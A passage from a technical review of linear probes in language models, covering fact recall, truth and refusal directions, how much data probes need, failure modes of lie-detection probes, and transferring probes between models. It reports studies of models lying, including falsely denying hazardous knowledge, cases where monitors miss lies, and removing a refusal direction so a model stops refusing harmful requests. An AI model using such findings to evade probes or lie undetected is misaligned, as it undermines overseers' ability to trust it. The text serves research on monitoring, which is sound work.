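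Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from the musician to "trumpet". Let s be the activation at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the activation at the last token in the last layer. Many layers of nonlinear arithmetic lie between them. The test is whether one linear map can stand in for all of it, for every musician:

o ≈ W·s + b

The researchers calculate W instead of training it. For each of eight example subjects, they calculate how much a slight change in each entry of s would change each entry of o, and then average the eight resulting tables. If activations had only one entry, each table would be a single slope. If all eight subjects had a slope of 2, one line would fit them all. If four had a slope of 5 and four had a slope of −1, the average would still be 2, but a line with that slope would fit none of them.

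They score the map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often it gives the same answer as the model. Causality is how often editing the subject's activation with the map makes the model give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They rely mostly on causality, because high faithfulness is easy to get when a barely trained model gives the same answer for nearly everyone. Neither score comes from a trained probe, so a low score doesn't show that a probe would fail to read the fact.

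The researchers measured exposure by counting how often each subject and its answer had appeared in the same training sequence, at eight points in OLMo's training. In the OLMo models, causality correlated with this count at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. Causality averaged above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. The point in training at which a relation passed this threshold made little difference. Relations that had passed it after 41 billion tokens, 2% of OLMo 7B's training, usually had a good map already.

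A relation whose pairs appear together 2,500 times could therefore be linear in OLMo 7B but not in OLMo 1B. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to say whether model size is the reason.

A model can also recall facts without a good linear map. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data 21 times on average.

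Merullo and colleagues claim only a correlation with frequency, because testing for causation would mean retraining the models on altered text, which would take too much compute. Common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, and counts rise during training as the model improves in general. But frequent relations succeed early, which suggests that general improvement isn't the whole explanation.

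### Guessing one model's training text from another

Merullo and colleagues also worked in the reverse direction, training a regression to predict how often a term appears in one model's training text from the quality of the linear maps that involve it. They then applied the regression to the other model and to relations not used to fit it. They adjusted for the sizes of the two training sets and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the actual frequency.

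| Predicted count | Tested on | From linear maps | From output probability and accuracy | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Answer alone | OLMo 7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject and answer together | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject and answer together | OLMo 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The regression improved most over guessing the average when predicting how often an answer appears in GPT-J's training text (0.65 against 0.31). For pairs in OLMo's training text, it did no better than guessing the average. Individual predictions can be far off. "Princess Diana" appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

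Even so, a rule learned on one model was somewhat useful on another trained on different text, so the link between frequency and linearity is probably not specific to OLMo.

### The same facts in different words

Merullo and colleagues counted how often facts appeared but did not measure how varied the wording was, and they speculate that wording has little effect. An older experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) gives reason to doubt this. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies.

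In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The models memorised these almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then tuned a model on questions about half of the people, but it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. When each person had five biographies, with the same facts reworded and shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

Probes helped explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes from the activation just before each one appears in the text. With one fixed biography, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Always guessing the most common employer would be right 1.5% of the time. With five shuffled biographies, the probe reached nearly 100% before the text had stated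 any attribute.

In the fixed order, the employer always follows the birth date, birth city, university and major. The model can predict the employer from that combination, so training does little to link it to the name alone. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has to predict it from the name. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models only a name and probed the resulting activations. The more accurate this probe was, the better the model answered questions after tuning.

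A model with 682 million parameters was trained 1,350 times on each biography, always in the same wording, and still failed on the questions, so repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. Each name had appeared with its employer more than 1,000 times, a count that was enough for a good linear map in OLMo 7B. The models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but a pair that appears thousands of times on the web usually appears in many wordings, so Merullo and colleagues' counts may partly measure variety.

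What a model learns about one person can also depend on text about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data and left the text about the original people unchanged. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. This effect would not show up in a count of how often each fact appears.

These probes read the last layer, so the results may not hold for the middle layers. Allen-Zhu and Li also let the probe slightly adjust the model's token embeddings, which makes it a little more powerful than an ordinary linear probe. A later paper, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), adapts the biographies to study how knowledge develops during training and also treats varied text as crucial. *Facts in Stats* (2025) finds that training on text with little diversity can impair generalisation.

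### Falsehoods and insults in the training text

For yes-or-no signals such as truth, a model may need training examples of both kinds. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a truth direction forms because false statements tend to appear together. In 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events with a definite label were false, and two events in the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that can tell one statement is false can therefore make better predictions about the next.

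They tested this by training small transformers on pairs of made-up facts. Both facts in a pair were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both had random answers. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is reading lowers a model's loss on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, and zero at ρ = 1, because there is then nothing to distinguish. At ρ = 0.99, the models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500. When every pair was correct, the signal never appeared in models that learned all their weights. Small transformers trained on sentences about real people and places went through the same two stages.

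Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism. If it also operates in large models, filtering is unlikely to remove the truth signal entirely, because the signal still appeared, though later, with only 0.1% false pairs.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They ran each mix with two random seeds. They then used linear probes on the output of each attention head to classify texts as toxic or non-toxic. Average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18).

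One proposed explanation is that a rare feature has to share its direction with other features. In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, as rare features became more common, their directions overlapped less with those of the other features.

The toxicity result is weaker evidence than the narrow interval suggests. All the attention heads come from a few training runs, so the interval doesn't measure how much the difference would vary if the models were retrained. The models with the most 4chan text also trained on 28% more tokens in total. A control with the same amount of extra clean text would show whether the toxic posts themselves caused the difference.

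None of these experiments measured Carmichael's error signal, which barely changed when Pythia 1.4B trained on deduplicated text.

### What tuning does to the error signal

Carmichael trained new probes on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. The last column shows the standard deviation of individual probes' scores on the base model.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | Variation between probes |
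|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.312 | +0.097 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.275 | 0.266 | −0.009 | 0.032 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.265 | +0.002 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.291 | +0.035 | 0.019 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.237 | +0.023 | 0.032 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.339 | +0.026 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.285 | −0.001 | 0.006 |

In four of the models, the change is smaller than the variation between probes. Mistral's rise is small, but its probes gave such similar results that the rise is hard to attribute to chance in fitting them.

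Qwen 2.5 0.5B is the exception, but part of its rise may come from a low base score. That score depends heavily on how much data the probe is trained on. It was 0.215 with 600 training tokens per activation entry and 0.248 with 1,000, and may not have levelled off at 1,000. Measured from 0.248, the rise would be 0.064, still the largest in the table.

The two versions can have similar scores but make different mistakes, since tuning changes which tokens a model predicts badly. These results show that a new probe usually works about as well after tuning, but they don't show that the old probe would.

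### Truth survives tuning better than refusal

A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its activations start in the same coordinate system, whereas a new seed would produce a different one. A probe trained on the base model is therefore more likely to work on the tuned model than on a model trained from a new seed. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this for truth and refusal in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

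To probe for truth, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and used the difference as the probe's direction. They built the probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Tuned probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
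| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the tuned model, the base model's probe did better than the tuned model's own probe on three sets and worse on the other three, never by more than 4 points. On statements about cities, the base model's probe scored 81% on the base model and 96% on the tuned one, so tuning made these statements easier to classify without requiring a new direction.

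However, the model had to label each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the probe read the last token before the answer. The probe may partly have detected the answer the model was about to give, which a monitor could get from the output. Comparing the probe's results with the model's own answers would show how much the probe adds.

Refusal behaved differently. Du and colleagues found a direction in each model from its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. This is what happened in the fully tuned Llama when they used directions from different stages of training:

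| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| Fully tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Model after the first tuning stage | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the fully tuned model, and it had a low cosine similarity with the tuned models' directions. But adding it after the first tuning stage made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so tuning probably developed most of the refusal behaviour.

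Du and colleagues picked the most effective layer and token position for each refusal direction. If those choices differed between models, that could explain some of the low similarity. The refusal experiments also measured control over behaviour, so a base-model probe might still recognise harmful requests in the tuned model even if its direction can't control refusals there.

Factual knowledge was in between. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned one almost always carried the fact over, but copying them the other way often failed. Tuning had apparently kept the old representations working and added new ones that the base model couldn't use. For sentence structure, the scores given earlier changed in different directions after tuning and were too imprecise to show a pattern.

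### Separating data from the rest of the recipe

Comparing released models can't show which part of a training recipe causes a difference, because several parts differ at once. Mistral 7B scored 0.220 higher than Llama 3.1 8B on the error signal, but the comparison can't separate the effects of data, tokenizer, optimizer and chance. Testing more model families doesn't solve the problem, since each has its own combination. Distillation is another possible cause in the Llama 3.2 models. Carmichael accepts that the comparisons between families are observational and calls for controlled training with different recipes.

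Such an experiment could use the shape that GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M share, because the signal was strong in one and weak in the other. Starting from Pythia's design and recipe, it would give each of four parts of training an alternative:

| What changes | Alternative | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A different mix of text | Total number of tokens, so new text replaces old text |
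| Tokenizer | A different vocabulary | The underlying text |
| Optimizer | A different optimizer and schedule | Text and its order |
| Distillation | Learning from a larger model's probabilities as well | Text and number of steps |

There are 16 combinations, but the eight with an even number of changes are enough to start with. Each alternative appears in four of them and is missing from the other four, and the remaining changes are balanced across the two groups. With three seeds per combination, the experiment needs 24 runs, and every comparison is between 12 runs and 12 others. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of each effect is

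0.05 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.02

so a true effect of 0.1 would be easy to detect. If the effect of one change depended on another, the researchers would have to train the other eight combinations to find out which pair was responsible.

A new tokenizer also changes the labels, so the researchers could label whole words instead of tokens. To do this, they would add up the losses of each word's tokens and probe the activation just before the word. They would also need a separate teacher for each tokenizer, since a model can't directly copy probabilities for tokens it doesn't have.

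Each run would need to cover about 67 billion tokens. Pythia 1B's score fell to 0.134 at 34 billion tokens and recovered by 67 billion, so stopping in between could make a healthy model look collapsed. Li and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter models on up to 26 billion tokens in under 12 hours with 16 GPUs. At that speed, 24 runs of 67 billion tokens would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, not counting the teachers, and less for models the size of Pythia 410M. Tuning all 24 finished models on the same conversations would then show whether tuning can restore a signal that pretraining has left weak. Carmichael's seven pairs can't show this because none of them started out collapsed.

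## How much depends on the data the probe is trained on?

A probe is trained on separate data from the language model. With too little data, or the wrong kind, the probe can fail to find signals that are recoverable. Carmichael's first measurement of Qwen 2.5 0.5B gave 0.134, low enough to count as collapsed. A probe trained on about five times as many tokens scored 0.248 on the same model.

### Too few tokens

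Carmichael tested seven amounts of training data on this model, whose activations have 896 entries:

| Training tokens per entry | Total training tokens | Confidence-controlled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 450 | 134,000 to 403,000 | 0.145 to 0.153 |
| 600 | 538,000 | 0.215 |
| 800 | 717,000 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 896,000 | 0.248 |

Carmichael used 600 tokens per entry for Qwen 2.5 0.5B instead of the study's usual 350, because at 350 the model would have been right at the detection floor of 0.15.

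The spread of the scores did not reveal the shortage of training data, because all seven probes trained on the same tokens and so had the same shortage. At 150 tokens per entry, the standard deviation between probes was only 0.005. The 95% interval for an average of seven such probes is about 0.005 either side, nowhere near 0.248. At 600 tokens per entry, the score was closer to its eventual value, yet the standard deviation was four times as large. To detect a shortage, a researcher has to vary the amount of data and check whether the score changes.

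Probes with larger data budgets in the sweep also trained for longer. Each probe made 20 passes through its data in batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 660 weight updates at the smallest budget and 4,400 at the largest. Some of the rise may therefore come from longer training. Training the small-budget probes for more passes would separate the two causes.

We don't know where the jump would come in other models. Qwen 2.5 14B's score rose only from 0.194 to 0.214 when the training data increased from 68 to 350 tokens per entry. Llama 3.2 3B still scored 0.091 with more than a million tokens, so a shortage of data like the one in the small Qwen model probably doesn't explain its low score.

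Researchers can check whether a probe is sensitive enough for a negative result to be informative by also probing for a control signal. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether a model represents continuations it doesn't go on to choose, did this with activations of 5,376 entries. The score for one control signal rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. With the smallest set, the probe could have missed most of a signal that was there.

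### More examples, or more kinds of example?

Some signals need far less data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie-detection probes on 100 to 3,000 replies from each of four large chat models and found that extra data helped only modestly.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, looked for the reason behind such differences. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training conversations, and Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them, mostly using one middle layer of Gemma 3 27B. A curve fitted to the scores gives the number of examples each probe needs:

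score with n examples = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here L is the starting score, U is the score the probe approaches as n grows, and k sets how steeply the score rises. When n equals m, the score is halfway between L and U. The median m was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following.

The test conversations for instruction following came in six kinds, such as unjustified refusals and answers that contradict a supplied document. When the training examples were all of the kind being tested, m was between 7 and 11 for all three signals, so instruction following was no harder to learn than the others. But an instruction-following probe trained on one kind scored an AUROC of 0.80 on the rest, compared with 0.98 for a high-stakes probe. A mixed training set for instruction following therefore had to be about five times as large as a set containing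 only the kind being tested.

Adding more training examples may never be enough if they don't include the right kinds of conversation. The instruction probe reached only 0.71 with 590 conversations when the language models writing them were given just a definition and one example. A probe trained on the same kinds of conversation as the test set reached 0.98. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that Gemma hardly represents whether it has followed an instruction.

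The choice of model mattered much less for these signals. The signal and the kind of test conversation explained 42–45% of the variation in m (on a logarithmic scale), while the probed model, the model that wrote the data and how detailed its prompt was together explained under 10%. This may not hold for every signal, since Wu and Wei's truth probes needed over eight times as many labels in Qwen 2.5 as in Qwen 3.5.

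### Wikipedia and web text

Carmichael also tested whether probes trained on Wikipedia work on C4, a large collection of general web pages, and compared them with probes trained on C4.

| Model | Web probe on web text | Wikipedia probe on web text | Wikipedia probe on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.223 | 0.192 | 0.300 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.029 | 0.191 | 0.255 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.021 | 0.190 | 0.263 |
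| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.046 | 0.159 | 0.286 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.010 | 0.155 | 0.313 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.047 | 0.151 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.033 | 0.041 | 0.091 |

The Wikipedia-trained probes kept between 45% and 75% of their score when tested on web text. Phi-3 Mini was the only model that showed the usual pattern, in which a probe does best on the kind of text it was trained on. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe trained on web text detected no signal on web text, but the Wikipedia-trained probe scored 0.191, so the signal was evidently present in the activations and training on web text failed to recover it.

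Carmichael's explanation is that web text is messier, so the regression that removes confidence produces noisier labels. A probe usually needs more examples when its labels are noisy, but both probes were trained on the same number of tokens. Training probes on different amounts of web text would test this explanation. Carmichael has no way of predicting which models will fail.

If Carmichael had used only web text, six of these seven models would have counted as collapsed. The web-text failures are evidence that the procedure is not circular, but they also show that it can miss a signal that a probe trained on other data detects. Any claim that a model is unreadable may therefore depend on the probe's training data.

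Llama 3.2 3B is last on both kinds of text, so its weakness may well be real. But both of its positive scores come from Wikipedia-trained probes, so a probe trained on other clean text, such as code, would be a useful check. The order of the other models is less stable, with Mistral 7B falling from first on Wikipedia to fifth on web text.

The test text can matter more than the model. In GPT-2 124M, the Wikipedia probe scored 0.288 on Wikipedia, 0.539 on Python code and 0.086 on OpenWebText, an imitation of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst models in the table. Carmichael suggests that code has many places, such as closing brackets and indentation, where it is easy to tell how hard the next token will be to predict.

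### Does the probe catch more errors than chance?

Carmichael then applied the Wikipedia probes to whole answers without any further training. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a supplied passage), MedQA (a multiple-choice medical exam) and TruthfulQA. Each answer's score was the average over its tokens. The probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of answers, and the table shows the share of all wrong answers that only the probe flagged.

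| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 10.9% | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| MedQA | 13.4% | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 12.7% | 10.9% | 13.1% |

Seven of the nine results are between 10.9% and 13.4%. For next-token errors in GPT-2, random flagging at the same rate would have caught 13.0%. Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for the question sets and therefore does not claim that the probes beat chance there.

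The missing baseline is simple to write down. If a random monitor flags a share f of answers, and confidence catches a share c of the errors, then

errors caught only by random flagging = f × (1 − c)

GPT-2's 13.0% corresponds to c = 35%. Qwen got 40% of the MedQA questions wrong, so a confidence monitor that flags 20% of answers could catch at most half of those errors, and would catch a fifth if it were no better than chance. This puts the random baseline between 10% and 16%. The probe's 13.4% falls inside that range, so it could be slightly better or slightly worse than random flagging.

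Phi-3 Mini's 4.1% on MedQA looks worse than random. Random flagging would score that low only if the confidence monitor had already caught about 80% of the errors. Publishing how many errors the monitor caught in each case would show whether the probe did worse than random. Used alone, the confidence monitor was more precise than the probe at every flag rate.

Training data probably also explains why the Wikipedia probes scored near chance on confident TruthfulQA errors, since the probe that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA itself worked well in the same version of Mistral 7B.

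### From one question set to another

Training on question sets doesn't guarantee transfer either. Cho and colleagues trained correctness probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify). They then trained on three of the four sets and tested on the fourth. All scores are AUC, and the last two columns are averages over the three sets other than TruthfulQA.

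| Model | TruthfulQA to TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to new sets | Several sets to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

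Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the new sets. Joint training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models and changed the models' ranking. Llama 3.2 3B has the highest score on TruthfulQA itself but ranks fourth of the five after joint training.

Cho and colleagues conclude that training on several datasets together finds a more general direction. But a single similar dataset might explain part of the gain, since the probe tested on SciQ had been trained on CommonsenseQA, another set of ordinary quiz questions. Training on CommonsenseQA alone would show how much variety adds.

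The GPT-2 models gained little, but even a new probe trained directly on SciQ or CommonsenseQA reached only 0.61 to 0.69 in them, so there was less signal to find. They are also the smallest models in the table and the only base models, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of being a base model.

Restricting the probe to a few directions also helped it transfer to other datasets. In Qwen2 7B, an ordinary probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. When Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to the five directions most closely related to the labels, the scores rose to 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. The ordinary probe had apparently fitted details specific to TruthfulQA.

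The clearest mismatch was with HaluEval, a set of true and made-up answers. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, below the chance level of 0.5. New probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher in the same models. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of the averages because its format is so different.

### What lie detectors learn instead

A below-chance score suggests that the probe has learned a feature that usually correlates with the signal but correlates negatively with it in the new data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several such features from earlier work on lie detection, including negation, text probability, scenarios that merely involve deception, and writing style.

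Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that separate lies from similar behaviour. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. They then put both answers after the same character prompt. In a separate compliance test, they asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in the requested format. The table shows AUROC for four of the earlier probes and the researchers' own.

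| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

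All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, treating disobedience as a sign of lying. The exception scored 0.956 but got every comparison backwards on another test. Training on more data did not prevent failure, since the probe trained on the largest dataset, with about 130,000 replies, scored 0.032.

The last two rows are the most informative. The new probe's training data added another topic, as well as questions in which the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so obeying the prompt no longer meant answering truthfully. The score on the compliance test rose from 0.105 to 1.000 in the same model. Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect score is unsurprising because they designed the data so that the probe would pass these tests. Other lookalikes probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of their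 lookalike tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

The type of lie in the training data also matters. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on direct lies and tested them on cases where Mistral Small 3.1 24B falsely denied knowing something hazardous. After each reply, the researchers asked the model whether it had been deceptive and read its activations two thirds of the way through the model. The probe trained on direct lies scored 0.12, while a probe trained on half of the new cases scored 0.95 on the other half. Reversing the first probe's output would give 0.88, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled examples of the new lies.

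Moustafa and colleagues also compared training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No single type was best on every test set, and mixing all three was not best on any. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) got better results from mixed training data in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on a single type of truth failed to detect flattering lies, but a probe trained on all the types did well on every type. Its training data included examples of each type in the test, whereas Moustafa and colleagues tested on situations missing from their training data. Variety seems to help most when it includes examples close to what the monitor will be used on.

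A developer who knows which lies to expect may do better with a specialised probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, gained 0.032 AUC by using one general probe and 0.108 by matching probes to types of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, which inflates the second figure. However, their tests on synthetic data suggest a similar gain is possible when the type of deception is known in advance.

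A probe can also transfer well to new subjects without detecting what it was meant to detect. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject detected lies about other subjects perfectly in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. But every lie came from a prompt with the same role-play wording, and every honest answer came from a short direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have recognised the wording. Testing them on lies elicited in a different way would show whether they had.

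### Would another sample give the same direction?

Even with the right kind of data, two samples can produce different probes. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They used pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. The direction is the average difference between the two activations, rescaled to length 1. They split 15 topics into two groups at random, calculated a direction d from each, and averaged over 100 splits:

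split-half agreement = average of d(first group) · d(second group)

Agreement is measured as a cosine, so 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Measured at each message's last token across four models, agreement was 0.74–0.87 in English, 0.59–0.76 in Hausa and 0.10–0.40 in Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, agreement in Yoruba was 0.101, while accuracy was 62.5%.

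Low agreement may simply be due to a small sample. Suppose each group's average difference is the true difference, with length 1, plus independent noise whose squared length is v. The cosine between the two groups' average differences is then about 1/(1 + v), so an agreement of 0.101 implies v ≈ 8.9, while 0.8 would require v = 0.25. Since v is inversely proportional to the number of topics, reaching 0.8 would take about 36 times as many topics, or roughly 270 per group. Said and colleagues caution that the assumptions behind such calculations may not hold for activations.

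Average-difference directions agreed more closely across samples than the weights of trained probes did in all 23 possible comparisons. But high agreement doesn't prove that a direction represents sentiment. In one model, the direction found by averaging over all the tokens in Yoruba messages had an agreement of 0.943 at layer 2, but it was almost identical to a direction for sentence length.

Split-half agreement is also a baseline for comparing directions from different datasets. Cho and colleagues found a cosine of 0.08, ignoring sign, between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions and took this as evidence that the datasets need different probes. If directions from two halves of TruthfulQA agreed no better than that, the low cosine would reflect noise. The below-chance transfer scores and near-perfect scores after retraining are better evidence that the datasets differ.

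## Can a probe made for one model be used on another?

Training a new probe takes labelled examples, which a developer may no longer have, for instance because the data was deleted or its owner can't share it. The alternative is to reuse the old probe, but copying its weights unchanged doesn't work between separately trained models, even when their sizes match. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same shape, and they scored at chance. Like two seeds of one model, these models don't share a coordinate system.

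Du and colleagues' truth probes usually still worked after instruction tuning, which starts from the base model's weights. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested a larger change. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied the same probes to instruction-tuned versions of these models and to versions that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on prompts like those used to train the probes.

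A 35° rotation does little harm because the old direction still captures cos 35° ≈ 0.82 of the distance between the two averages. A random rotation would turn the direction by roughly 90°, and at exactly 90° the old direction would capture none of that distance.

### Fitting a map between two models

In the opening example, the probe from model 1, with weights (1, −1) and constant −1, failed on the rotated model 2. Two unlabelled tokens are enough to repair it. Suppose a researcher runs both models on the same text. One token has the activation (1, 0) in model 1 and (0, 1) in model 2, and another has (0, 1) in model 1 and (−1, 0) in model 2. The only linear map that takes both back from model 2 to model 1 turns (u, v) into (v, −u). Applying the old probe to the result gives

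score = v − (−u) − 1 = u + v − 1

which is exactly the new probe that worked on model 2. In general, if h₁ ≈ M·h₂ + c, then

w·h₁ + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h₂ + (w·c + b)

where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped. The carried probe is again a linear probe, so it takes no more computation to run than the original, and M can connect models of different widths. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that a probe needs the map from the new model to the old one, while a steering vector needs the map in the other direction.

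A map cannot recover information that the new model lacks. If model 2 stored only the sum of model 1's two entries, no map could recover their difference, which the probe reads. A map can also fail because of the text used to fit it. Suppose every token in that text has two equal entries in model 1, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), which become (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) in model 2. The correct rotation fits these pairs perfectly, but so does a reflection that turns (u, v) into (−u, v).

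| Token | Guess | Activation, model 2 | Score with the rotation | Score with the reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| B | right | (−4, 3) | −2 | 0 |
| C | right | (−2, 2) | −1 | −1 |
| D | wrong | (0, 2) | 1 | −3 |
| E | wrong | (−2, 4) | 1 | −3 |
| F | wrong | (−3, 5) | 1 | −3 |

With the reflection, the map has no error on the fitting text, but the probe ranks every correct guess above every error, which is backwards. Real text varies in more directions than this, but it varies so little in some of them that a map can get those directions wrong and still fit almost as well.

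### How well carried probes work across families

The broadest test so far is Alpman and Altun's *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026). They transferred probes in both directions between every pair of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations of the two classes. For each pair of models, they fitted a map on activations from 600 unlabelled sentences, taken 60% of the way through each model's layers. They used orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation or reflection that brings the paired activations closest together.

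The AUROC figures below cover the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. Pairs involving Llama or OLMo scored about the same or up to 0.02 lower. The last column, which covers all six models, shows how many labelled examples it would take to train a new probe that performs as well as the transferred one.

| Data | Model's own probe | Carried probe | Equivalent labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
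| hh-rlhf (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 19 |
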